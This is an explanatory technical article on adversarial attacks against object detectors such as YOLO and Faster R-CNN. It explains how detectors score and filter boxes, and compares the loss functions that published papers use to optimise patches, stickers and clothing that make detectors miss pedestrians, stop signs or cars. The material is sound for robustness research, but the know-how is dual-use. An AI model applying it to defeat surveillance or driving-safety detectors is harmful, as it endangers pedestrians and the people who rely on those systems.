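# Lowering an object detector's confidence versus making it miss: attack objectives and how their effects are measured

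## How a detector turns scores into detections

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Software then discards every box whose score is below a chosen cut-off, called the confidence threshold. Driving systems, robots and surveillance cameras act on the boxes that remain. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, that makes the detector's output wrong.

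An attack can lower an object's score but leave its box in the detector's final list, or it can lower the score so far that the box is removed and the detector misses the object. These two effects are easy to confuse. They are nearly the same inside the network but very different for anyone who relies on the list, and the difference arises in the steps that turn the network's raw numbers into that list.

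### Candidate boxes and their scores

A detector starts with far more boxes than the image has objects. The original YOLO (*You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) began a widely used family of one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes together in one pass through one network. It divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes for each cell, which makes 98 candidates for any image, even one that contains no objects.

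Each candidate comes with a number that stands for two things at once: the probability that the box contains any object (its objectness) and the overlap between the box and the object's true outline. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. Each grid cell also gives a probability for every class, on the assumption that an object is there. The confidence score is the product:

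confidence score = Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

The true overlap is unknown when the detector is running, so the network learns to estimate the last two factors as a single number. If a pedestrian's box gets 0.95 for that number and 0.95 for the class "pedestrian", its score is 0.90. Part of the score reflects how well the box fits, so 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance that a pedestrian is present. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the same formula.

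Two-stage detectors use objectness differently. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a first network scores about 20,000 reference boxes on a typical image for objectness, which the paper defines as membership in any of the object classes as against background. After a first round of duplicate removal, about 2,000 boxes remain, and at test time up to 300 of the highest-scoring go on to the second stage, which is the detector from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). It applies a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one, over all the object classes plus a "background" class. The probability of "pedestrian" is the confidence score for "pedestrian", and objectness is not part of that score. The detector can therefore miss a pedestrian either because the first stage ranks the region too low to pass it on or because the second stage assigns it to background.

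Transformer detectors have no proposal stage. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which has a fixed set of learned slots called object queries. Each query yields one box and one softmax over the classes plus "no object". The queries far outnumber the objects in a typical image, so most queries predict "no object". The score of a reported pedestrian is the probability that the softmax gives to the pedestrian class.

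Some newer one-stage models have dropped objectness too. YOLOv8, which Ultralytics released in January 2023, has one output branch for the class and one for the box but none for objectness, as *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026) describes. *Fracture Detection in Pediatric Wrist Trauma X-ray Images Using YOLOv8 Algorithm* (2023) describes a detector built on the same design, whose class branch is trained with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

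When an attack lowers the probability of "pedestrian" under a softmax, the lost probability must go to another class or to background. With separate yes-or-no scores, an attack can lower all the classes together. An attack on objectness has no direct counterpart in a model without an objectness output. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that for such models the class confidence takes the place of objectness.

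### Removing duplicates and applying the threshold

Several candidate boxes usually cover the same pedestrian. Most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes as a loop. NMS moves the highest-scoring box to the final list, deletes every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit (0.3 by default in two of the detectors tested in the paper), and repeats with the boxes that are left. The loop runs separately for each class.

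Suppose three heavily overlapping pedestrian boxes have scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70. NMS keeps the 0.90 box and deletes the others. If an attack lowers only that box's score, to 0.30, NMS keeps the 0.85 box instead. The attacked box's score has fallen by 0.60, but the confidence drop, meaning the fall in the object's score from the clean image to the attacked one, is only 0.05. To cause a miss, the attack must also lower the score of every box that could replace the top one. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, found that an earlier patch designed against image classifiers did not harm detectors. They attributed this to the number of targets, roughly 20,000 regions in Faster R-CNN.

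NMS can also cause a miss without an attack. If two people stand close together, the second person's box may overlap the first person's by more than the limit, and NMS deletes it as a duplicate. Bodla and colleagues illustrate this with two horses scored 0.95 and 0.80. Their alternative, Soft-NMS, keeps the overlapping box but lowers its score, in this example to 0.40. The second horse stays in the ranked list, but a system with a threshold of 0.50 still misses it. Before attributing a miss to an attack, evaluators should check that the object survived the same post-processing on the clean image.

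DETR does not use NMS. Its training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction and pushes all other predictions towards "no object", so the network learns not to produce duplicates. Some convolutional detectors now use one-to-one training too. YOLOv8 needed NMS, according to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), but its successor YOLO26 can run without it. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS.

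With ordinary NMS, software can apply the confidence threshold before or after removing duplicates and get the same result, because a box below the threshold can only delete boxes that score even lower. The threshold's value strongly affects which boxes count as detections, and whoever deploys the detector can change it without altering the network. A low threshold that produces many false alarms is acceptable in a search tool but may not be in a system that stops a machine at every detection. A claim that an attack made the detector miss a pedestrian is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

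### Counting hits, false alarms and misses

To score a detector, evaluators compare its boxes with hand-drawn ones. A box counts as a match if its class is right and its IoU with the hand-drawn box meets a set criterion, often 0.5. Suppose the hand-drawn box around a pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The two boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This detection passes at a criterion of 0.5 and fails at 0.7. As Redmon and colleagues pointed out, the same error lowers the IoU more for small objects. For a distant pedestrian only 20 pixels wide, a 10-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.33.

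A reported box is a true positive if it matches an object and a false positive if it matches nothing or falls on an object that already has a match. A miss, or false negative, is an object for which no box passes both the confidence threshold and the overlap criterion. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

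A test set contains five pedestrians, and a detector outputs six boxes for it after NMS. Each row gives the precision and recall of all boxes up to and including that row.

| Score | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |

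At a threshold of 0.50, the detector reports the top four boxes. Three are true positives and one is a false positive, so precision is 0.75. The detector finds three of the five pedestrians and misses two, so recall is 0.60.

Average precision (AP) uses the whole ranked list instead of a single threshold. It is the area under the precision-recall curve. Each newly found pedestrian adds 0.20 of recall at the precision of its row, and the pedestrian that no box matches adds nothing, so AP is 0.20 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) = 0.68. The pedestrian at 0.40 counts toward AP even though a system with a threshold of 0.50 never reports that box. AP also depends on the order of the scores and not on their size, so it is an awkward measure of a confidence drop.

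The mean of AP over all classes is mAP. Many benchmarks also average over several IoU criteria, from 0.5 to 0.95. Definitions of AP vary. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, define it as precision averaged over the classes at one IoU criterion, rather than as the area under the precision-recall curve.

### What an attack can do to one pedestrian

Attacks differ in where they change the image and in what the attacker knows. An adversarial patch is an image region optimised to change the detector's output when it appears in the scene. The default patch used by Liu and colleagues was a 40-by-40-pixel square in the corner of the image. A whole-image perturbation alters pixels everywhere, usually too slightly for a person to notice. A digital test edits the image file directly, while a physical test puts a printed pattern in front of a camera, where lighting, viewing angle and the printer's colours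 affect the result. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker has at most its outputs and often prepares the attack on a different model, hoping it also works on the target.

Return to the pedestrian with a clean score of 0.90, a well-placed box and a threshold of 0.50.

In the original YOLO, a pedestrian's score could fall from about 0.90 to 0.60, a confidence drop of 0.30, because the box's own confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.63 while the class probability stays at 0.95. The detector still reports the pedestrian, so a count of misses stays at zero.

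At a score of 0.30, the confidence has dropped by 0.60 and is 0.20 below the threshold of 0.50. If no other box on the pedestrian passes, this is a miss, but only at this threshold. The pedestrian would still be detected if the threshold were 0.25, and would already have been missed at a score of 0.60 if it were 0.70.

In a **wrong-class** outcome, the box stays where it was, but most of the class probability moves from "pedestrian" to "bicycle", so the detector reports a bicycle with high confidence in the right place. Class-by-class matching counts this as a missed pedestrian and a false bicycle. A vehicle that brakes for any obstacle still detects one, but a vehicle that predicts how pedestrians move gets the wrong input. With a softmax, a low pedestrian score can accompany either a wrong class or no detection. If "pedestrian" falls to 0.30 and "bicycle" gets 0.60, the detector outputs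 a bicycle. If the probability goes to background instead, it outputs nothing for that object.

If the box moves 25 pixels while the score stays at 0.90 and the label stays "pedestrian", its IoU with the hand-drawn box falls to 0.33. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, evaluators record a miss and a false positive. A running system has no hand-drawn box for comparison, so it places the pedestrian at the displaced position.

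Real attacks mix these outcomes. In one example from Liu and colleagues, YOLO detected a sofa and a person where there was a bicycle, with a box that had shrunk to a dot.

Of the four outcomes, only the score of 0.60 leaves the pedestrian correctly detected. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues has no separate category for this outcome. It lists attackers' aims as vanished objects, invented objects, wrong labels, unspecified errors and slower processing. But in the survey's table of which part of the detector each method attacks, most methods target the confidence score.

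## Why attacks optimise a score instead of a miss

In most published attacks, the attacker lowers a detector's score and then counts the resulting misses, although the attacker could in principle search directly for an image change that makes the detector miss an object such as a pedestrian. The score serves as a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that an optimiser lowers in place of the yes-or-no outcome the attacker wants.

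*Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that alters only the background around an object. The paper defines the attack's goal as emptying the detector's list of boxes, but the loss the attack minimises is the average confidence of the boxes still on the list, plus a term for their size.

Attacks on pedestrian detectors have the same split. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, wanted a printed patch to hide the person holding it, but their main loss was the highest objectness in the image. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, list the losses of nine earlier patch attacks designed to work across detectors. All nine use objectness, the class score or the product of the two, and two also involve IoU. The nine papers measured success by mAP, by attack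 success rate (the share of attacked objects or images that meet a stated success criterion) or by both. A benchmark of defences, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), also describes object or class confidence as the typical loss.

A few papers name lower confidence as the goal. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patches against a detector that finds cars from above. They call reduced detection confidence the attacker's primary objective and want the vehicle "either not detected or detected with significantly reduced confidence". *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) also defines the attacker's objective as reducing confidence for a chosen class, although it introduces such patches as a way to suppress detections.

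Woo and Lee minimise the maximum objectness, as Thys and colleagues did to hide people, so a reader cannot tell from the loss whether an attack was meant to cause misses or only to weaken detections. The optimisation can also produce both effects at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) minimises the average object confidence, and in its example images the detector misses more objects and gives lower scores to those it still reports.

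### A count of misses has no useful gradient

Most of these attacks use gradient descent. The attack keeps the detector's weights fixed and calculates whether a tiny change to each pixel of the patch would raise or lower the loss. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The patch optimised in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) had 250 × 150 pixels in three colours, or 112,500 adjustable numbers. Testing them one at a time would be too slow to be practical, but a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all of them. As Thys and colleagues point out, this works only if every operation between the patch and the loss can pass a gradient back.

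A miss cannot. Let s_max be the highest score among the well-placed boxes on a pedestrian, and let t be the confidence threshold. Then:

miss = 1 if s_max < t, and 0 otherwise

The miss count is a step function of the score. For a pedestrian with a score of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.50, lowering the score to 0.89 or even 0.51 leaves the miss count at 0. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the function jumps and has no slope. At a score of 0.90, the gradient is therefore zero for every pixel, so the optimiser changes none of them. Counting misses over a thousand images does not help, because the gradient of the total is a sum of a thousand zeros.

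Unlike a miss, the confidence score can change by small amounts. An attacker can count a fall from 0.90 to 0.89 as progress and use the gradient to see which pixels contributed to it.

Attackers can work without gradients by trying many candidates and keeping the best, but this becomes harder as the number of adjustable values grows. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut shapes out of heat-blocking material to hide people from thermal cameras. One earlier attack they compared against used evolutionary search to find its shape, because gradients could not be computed through its method of drawing the outline. They report that this attack lowered the detector's confidence in pedestrians only slightly, which they attribute to the inefficient search. Their own attack also uses a different representation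 of shapes, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of having a gradient.

### The victim's threshold is often unknown

Even if a miss had a gradient, an attacker would need to know which threshold to aim for, and thresholds vary widely. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) give 25% as the default for YOLOv2 but used 10% in their tests. They then ran the same videos through an implementation of Faster R-CNN whose default threshold is 80%.

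An attack that aimed only for a miss at a threshold of 0.8 could stop once the score reached 0.79, but the object would be detected again if the operator lowered the threshold slightly. Yong and colleagues argue that operators lower the threshold when they are worried about missed objects and raise it when false alarms are the bigger problem. In their tests on YOLOv3, the evolutionary-search attack succeeded on about 95% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.8 but on only 10% at 0.6. About 85% of the attacked pedestrians must therefore have had scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

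Pushing the score as low as possible helps an attacker who doesn't know the detector's threshold, because a score of 0.05 is a miss at any threshold above 0.05. The distance below the threshold, called the margin, also means the attack can still succeed if poor lighting or a bad viewing angle raises the score slightly.

The two reasons explain different choices. Eykholt and colleagues knew the threshold of the detector they attacked and still minimised a probability, so the lack of a gradient was enough reason for them to do so. An unknown threshold explains why an attacker would keep lowering a score that is already below the usual threshold.

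### Losses based on the highest score

An object disappears only when its best remaining box fails the threshold, so many attacks minimise the maximum over boxes. Eykholt and colleagues introduced an early version, which they call the disappearance attack loss:

loss = max over all grid cells and boxes of Pr(stop sign)

The attacked version of YOLOv2 has 19 × 19 cells with five boxes each, so the attack takes the highest stop-sign probability across 1,805 boxes. The detector applies its threshold to the product of objectness and class probability, which can never exceed the class probability alone. Once the highest stop-sign probability is below the threshold, no stop-sign box can pass. The optimiser lowers the average of this maximum over many simulated positions and rotations of the sign. Extra terms in the objective keep the pattern smooth and its colours printable.

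Eykholt and colleagues optimised a probability but evaluated the attack by counting misses. They filmed the altered signs while approaching from 30 feet (about 9 metres) and counted the frames in which YOLOv2 reported no stop sign. With a poster covering the whole sign, this happened in 202 of 236 frames indoors (85.6%) and 156 of 215 outdoors (72.5%). With two stickers, it happened in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. These tests used a threshold of 10%, so a miss required a lower score than at YOLOv2's default of 25%.

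Thys and colleagues tested which score to minimise. They trained patches against YOLOv2 with three losses: the maximum objectness, the class score for "person", and the product of objectness and class score. They placed the patches digitally on people in test images from the Inria pedestrian dataset and measured recall at a threshold of 0.4. They counted YOLOv2's own detections on the clean images as the correct answers, so recall on those images is 100% by definition. They used a patch of random noise as a control, to measure how much recall falls just because a patch covers part of the person.

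| Patch | Recall at threshold 0.4 | Share of people missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Random noise | 87.14% | 12.86% |
| Minimised class score | 77.58% | 22.42% |
| Minimised objectness × class score | 39.31% | 60.69% |
| Minimised objectness | 26.46% | 73.54% |

The objectness patch caused the most misses. The class-score patch raised the miss rate by less than 10 percentage points more than random noise did. Thys and colleagues found that minimising the class score tends to make the detector label a person as another class. One patch, optimised on the product of the two scores, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. The researchers add that such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose training data lacked that class. Relabelling does not fully explain the class-score patch's weak result, because class-by-class matching would count a person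 relabelled as a teddy bear as a miss.

This ranking comes from one detector and one dataset. A later paper, *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), notes conflicting findings on objectness and class score and evaluates both again for attacks that hide objects. For attacks that change an object's label, it uses only the class score, since the box has to stay where it is.

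The product remains in use because it is the number that many detectors compare with the threshold. Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023), in *AdvART*, optimised patches that resemble artwork. Over N images, their detection loss is:

loss = (1/N) × Σ over images of max over boxes of (objectness × class probability)

They say that lowering objectness leads to no detection, while lowering class probability leads to a wrong label. The product of the two scores can fall if either one falls, so a low product does not show which one fell. They use only the top box in each image to save computing time.

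Minimising the maximum score also has a weakness, because only the highest-scoring box contributes a gradient at each step. In the NMS example, the three overlapping pedestrian boxes score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, so at first only the 0.90 box counts. Once its score falls below 0.85, the second box becomes the maximum, and later the third. The loss eventually reaches every box, but if the boxes respond to different parts of the patch, a change that lowers one score can raise another.

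### Losses that count many boxes

Averaging brings every box into every step. *CDUPatch* (2025), an attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared images, minimises the mean score of N boxes:

loss = (1/N) × Σ s_i

It calls this "average precision loss", but the formula contains neither precision nor recall and is unrelated to the AP used to evaluate detectors.

The mean confidence can fall without the detector missing the object. For the three pedestrian boxes, the mean is 0.82. Lowering the weakest box from 0.70 to 0.10 reduces the mean to 0.62, but the pedestrian still has a box at 0.90, so the confidence drop is zero. The maximum, unlike the mean, correctly shows no progress for this object.

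The loss also depends on which boxes enter the mean. Lian and colleagues average over the detected boxes of each class and then over the detected classes. Suppose the detector reports two objects of one class, with scores of 0.90 and 0.30, at a threshold of 0.25. The mean is 0.60. If the attack lowers the second score to 0.20, the detector no longer reports that object and the mean rises to 0.90. The gradient on the remaining box is still useful, but the value of the loss is a poor measure of how close the attack is to removing every detection.

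Wu and colleagues used a sum that ignores boxes once their scores are low enough. A detector first gives each candidate box a raw score S_i, which is positive if the box seems to contain an object and negative if it does not. In their one-stage detectors this score measures the "person" class, and in their two-stage detectors it measures general objectness. Their loss, averaged over training images and random changes to the patch's appearance, is:

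loss = Σ over candidate boxes of max(S_i + 1, 0)²

A box with a raw score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a box at 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. If a sigmoid converts the raw score to a value between 0 and 1, then 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.50 and −1 to about 0.27. Wu and colleagues stop penalising scores at −1 to avoid wasting the patch's "capacity" on boxes already far below the usual threshold. They sum the loss over all candidate boxes so that NMS has no replacement box to keep.

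The cut-off builds an assumption about the threshold into the loss. It leaves a small margin below a threshold of 0.50, but a box whose score stops at 0.27 would still pass YOLOv2's default of 0.25. Eykholt and colleagues used a similar cut-off in the opposite direction for an attack that makes the detector detect stop signs that are not there. Their loss stops raising a box's objectness once it exceeds 0.2 and then raises only the class probability.

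Yong and colleagues also count every candidate box associated with the target, before NMS, but use a logarithm:

loss = −Σ log(1 − s_i)

A box with a score of 0.10 adds 0.11 to this sum, a box with a score of 0.50 adds 0.69, and a box with a score of 0.99 adds 4.61. Each term is the binary cross-entropy loss the detector would have in training if that box were labelled empty. If the boxes were independent, minimising the sum would be the same as maximising the probability that all of them are empty. Yong and colleagues apply this loss to both stages of Faster R-CNN.

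### Adding the position of the box

Except for Lian and colleagues' size term, all the losses so far depend only on scores. Ordinary evaluation, however, also counts a badly placed box as a miss, even though a car would probably still brake for it. Cao and colleagues object to counting this as a successful attack. Their stricter measure, the Practical Attack Success Rate, is the share of images in which at least one person has no reported box overlapping them at all.

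They designed the Localization-Confidence Suppression Loss to match that measure. For each image, it takes the ten boxes with the highest product of objectness and "person" score. It multiplies each product by the box's IoU with the largest person in the image and keeps the highest result:

loss = max over the top 10 boxes of (objectness × person score × IoU)

The optimiser minimises the average over a batch of images. Cao and colleagues chose the largest person because that person is usually closest to the vehicle, and because they count an attack as successful if it hides at least one person.

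A pilot experiment showed why IoU cannot replace the score as the attack objective. Minimising IoU alone reduced it only to about 0.6, the confidence stayed high and the detector still found the person. Minimising the score alone worked better, but the final output could still be a less accurate box with moderate confidence.

The product does not fully remove this problem, because a box the detector reports can have the same loss as one it discards. A box with a score of 0.60 and an IoU of 0.30 gives a loss of 0.18, and so does a perfectly placed box with a score of 0.18. At a score threshold of 0.50, the detector reports the first box and discards the second. The Practical Attack Success Rate counts the first box as a failed attack.

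Cao and colleagues compared their full method with T-SEA, an earlier attack that minimises objectness and from which they took most of their training procedure. They trained patches on each of eight detectors and tested each patch on all eight. Their method had the higher Practical Attack Success Rate in 61 of the 64 combinations. For patches trained on YOLOv2, it achieved 71.3% on YOLOv2 itself, compared with 67.2% for T-SEA, and 47.5% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 26.0%. The full method also pads some training images so that people appear smaller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

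*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses separate terms for confidence and position. One term is the mean confidence of all pedestrian candidates, and another is their IoU with the real pedestrian, weighted by confidence. A third penalises overlap among the most confident boxes. Its stated aim is to help NMS remove those boxes, but ordinary NMS is more likely to keep boxes that overlap less.

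### What happens to very confident detections

Two losses can both fall as the score falls and still treat a confident detection very differently. The difference comes from the sigmoid. A network produces a raw number z, called the logit, and the sigmoid turns it into a score s:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The derivative of this function is:

ds/dz = s(1 − s)

If the attack minimises s itself, s(1 − s) is the gradient with respect to the logit. If it minimises −log(1 − s), the derivative with respect to s is 1/(1 − s), and the chain rule gives:

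1/(1 − s) × s(1 − s) = s

The factor 1 − s, which is close to zero for a confident detection, cancels out. The table also gives the gradient of Wu and colleagues' loss, assuming their raw score is the logit z. This gradient is 2(z + 1) when z is above −1 and zero otherwise.

| Score s | Logit z | Minimising s | Minimising −log(1 − s) | Squared loss with a stop at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 11.19 |
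| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 |

The gradients are best compared within each column, because an attacker can rescale a whole column by changing the step size. When the attack minimises s, the gradient of a box at 0.99 is about 25 times smaller than that of a box at 0.50, and nine times smaller than that of a box at 0.10, which most thresholds would already discard. In a plain sum or mean of scores, the most confident detections therefore have the least influence on the patch, although their scores must drop the most before they become misses.

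With −log(1 − s), the order reverses. The box at 0.99 has twice the gradient of the box at 0.50 and about ten times that of the box at 0.10. Wu and colleagues' loss puts even more weight on confident boxes and none on the box at 0.10.

Suppose an attack starts at a score of 0.99 and repeatedly subtracts the gradient of its loss from the logit. Minimising −log(1 − s) takes the score below 0.50 in six steps, while minimising s takes about 110. The score stays close to its starting value for most of those 110 steps. For both losses, the gradient shrinks as the score approaches zero but never reaches zero itself, so minimising either loss keeps lowering the score.

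Real attacks change the logits only indirectly, by changing pixels, so these step counts do not predict training time. Many of the attacks also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. If a patch targets only one very confident box, Adam makes up for much of the weak gradient. It cannot correct the balance between boxes, because it rescales their gradients only after they have been added together. The imbalance therefore matters most when one patch has to work on boxes or images with very different confidence.

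Taking the maximum leaves only one box per image in the loss, but images can still differ in their influence. If the highest score is 0.99 in one image and 0.50 in another, the second has about 25 times the influence on a loss that averages the two maxima. The same holds for a softmax class probability, because its derivative with respect to that class's own logit is also s(1 − s).

Yong and colleagues tested their attack on targets for which this difference is largest, the 120 or so pedestrians in the test set that the detector scored most confidently. Their attack outperformed the earlier ones at every threshold, but it differed from them both in its loss and in how it represented and optimised the shape, so the result does not show how much the logarithm contributed.

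## How a deeper drop competes with more misses

An attack that lowers scores more on average does not always cause more misses. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.50 gives each of four pedestrians a score of 0.90. Attack A lowers all four scores to 0.55. The mean confidence drop is 0.35, but the detector still reports every pedestrian. Attack B lowers two scores to 0.45 and leaves the other two at 0.90. Its mean drop is 0.225, but the detector misses half of the pedestrians.

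Changing the threshold changes which attack looks stronger, although the scores stay the same:

| Confidence threshold | Misses under Attack A | Misses under Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.60 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Attack B causes more misses than Attack A only at thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55. Attack A causes more between 0.55 and 0.90, and neither causes any below 0.45.

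Attack A removes 1.40 of confidence in total. Bringing one pedestrian below the threshold takes slightly more than 0.40, so the same total could have hidden three of the four. But an attacker cannot simply shift the reduction from one pedestrian to another, because the same printed patch has to work on all of them. A colour change that lowers one person's score may leave another's unchanged or even raise it. An attacker who could optimise a separate patch for each pedestrian would face much less of this conflict.

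Some evaluations would rank Attack A first. *ARMOR* (2026), a defence for detectors that find cars from above, uses the average confidence over all labelled objects as its main measure of whether a patch lets a car evade detection. That average is 0.55 for Attack A and 0.675 for Attack B, so Attack A looks stronger even though it hides nobody at a threshold of 0.50. *ARMOR* also reports the standard deviation, which would be 0 for Attack A and 0.225 for Attack B. This would show that Attack B affects objects unevenly, but not how many the detector misses.

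### How each loss divides the effort

The two attacks have the following values under three kinds of loss. The "mean excess" is the average amount by which scores exceed 0.50, counting scores below 0.50 as zero.

| Quantity | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.55 | 0.675 |
| Highest score | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Mean excess over 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Pedestrians missed at 0.50 | 0 | 2 |

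All three losses are lower for Attack A, including the one built around the threshold. A loss would rank Attack B first only if it were steep near 0.50 and almost flat elsewhere. A pedestrian detected with 0.90 confidence would then contribute almost no gradient, the same problem that makes a miss count unusable as a loss.

The losses differ more in which scores they lead the optimiser to lower next. If the loss is a mean, a drop of 0.10 counts the same from any starting score. A drop from 0.90 to 0.80 counts as much as one from 0.55 to 0.45, which makes the detector miss the pedestrian, or one from 0.30 to 0.20, when the detector had already missed them.

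However, minimising a mean does not push all scores down equally, because very confident detections have weak gradients. Once one pedestrian's score starts to fall, that pedestrian influences the patch more than those still at 0.90, until its score reaches 0.10. The optimiser can therefore produce a result like Attack B, even though Attack A would have given a lower loss.

Minimising the maximum score over the whole image always targets the highest-scoring pedestrian, so the four scores tend to fall together. Hiding two pedestrians does not reduce the loss while the others stay at 0.90. If the patch is too weak to bring every score below the threshold, the result looks like Attack A. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) builds on the training procedure of Thys and colleagues and still minimises the maximum objectness.

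A loss that stops at the threshold ignores an object once the detector misses it. *DOEPatch* (2023), for example, counts only candidate boxes whose "person" score exceeds a set value. Starting from Attack B, the optimiser would try to lower only the scores of the two pedestrians at 0.90. The hidden pedestrians' scores can then rise as the patch changes, because the loss doesn't count them again until they exceed the threshold.

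Yong and colleagues saw a mild form of this. They set the confidence loss to zero whenever it fell below 0.1, and late in training it fluctuated between 0 and 0.1. This cutoff was low enough for the fluctuation not to matter at ordinary thresholds, because with their logarithmic loss, a total below 0.1 means no candidate box can score above about 0.095.

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, appear to have stopped rewarding lower scores much earlier. They wanted one patch to hide every object in the image, and their loss averaged objectness over the detections after setting negative values to zero. This only matters for raw scores, because a score between 0 and 1 is never negative. A raw score of 0 corresponds to an objectness of 0.50, which was also their confidence threshold. If they did use raw scores, their loss stopped rewarding any further drop once a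 detection's objectness reached that threshold, below which the object counts as missed.

### Candidate boxes that survive

So far each pedestrian has had one box. Wu and colleagues put the real number of candidates overlapping an object in the hundreds or thousands. The earlier example of a pedestrian with three overlapping boxes, at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, is enough to show the difficulty:

| Scores after the attack | Highest remaining score | Confidence drop | Missed at 0.50? |
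|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 | no |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | no |
| 0.55, 0.52, 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | no |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | yes |

Lowering two boxes to 0.30 removes a total of 1.15 of confidence, while lowering all three to 0.45 removes 1.10, but the detector misses the pedestrian only in the second case. To make the detector miss one object, the attack therefore has to spread the reduction over all of that object's boxes. Across several objects, concentrating the reduction on a few of them can produce more misses. An average over every box in the image does not distinguish between these two situations.

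In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) optimise the shape and position of small patches as well as their colours. Their loss weights each box's class score by its IoU with the real object, so a box with an IoU of 0.9 counts almost twice as much as one with an IoU of 0.5. Boxes that no longer pass the detector's thresholds drop out of the loss. Zhu and colleagues argue that targeting only the highest-scoring box slows the optimisation and leads to worse patch positions, because the highest-scoring box keeps changing. Treating all detectable boxes equally is more stable, but most of those boxes fit the object poorly and pull the patch towards the wrong place.

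*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* argues for attacking position as well as confidence. If an attack lowers only the class confidence, the predicted coordinates may still be accurate, and post-processing can recover a valid detection. This can happen only if some box still passes the threshold.

A loss can also fall with almost no effect on the detection of objects if it depends mainly on one box. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, suspect that this explains their weak results with the DPATCH attack of Liu and colleagues. DPATCH trains a patch to make the detector output a box at the patch's location, so one grid cell dominates the loss. In Lee and Kolter's tests, the detector often reported the patch with high confidence and still detected everything else. Their own loss includes every grid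 cell that a real object's box overlaps. Their patch reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4 to single digits.

### A comparison that measured both outcomes

Few comparisons of losses measure both how far the scores fall and how many objects disappear. Thys and colleagues compared their three losses by the number of people missed. Cao and colleagues compared IoU alone, IoU multiplied by either objectness or class score, and the product of all three. The full product did best on both of their success rates and on mAP, but they did not report how much confidence remained after the attack.

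Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, come closest. They designed shirts, trousers and hats to hide a walking person from YOLOv3 throughout a video. The frames compete for the pattern as the four pedestrians do. Each frame's loss is the objectness of the person box that best overlaps the real person. The attack weights each frame in proportion to e^(2 × loss), so a frame at 0.90 has about five times the weight of a frame at 0.10. Replacing the 2 with 0 would give a plain mean, and replacing it with a very large number would approach a maximum.

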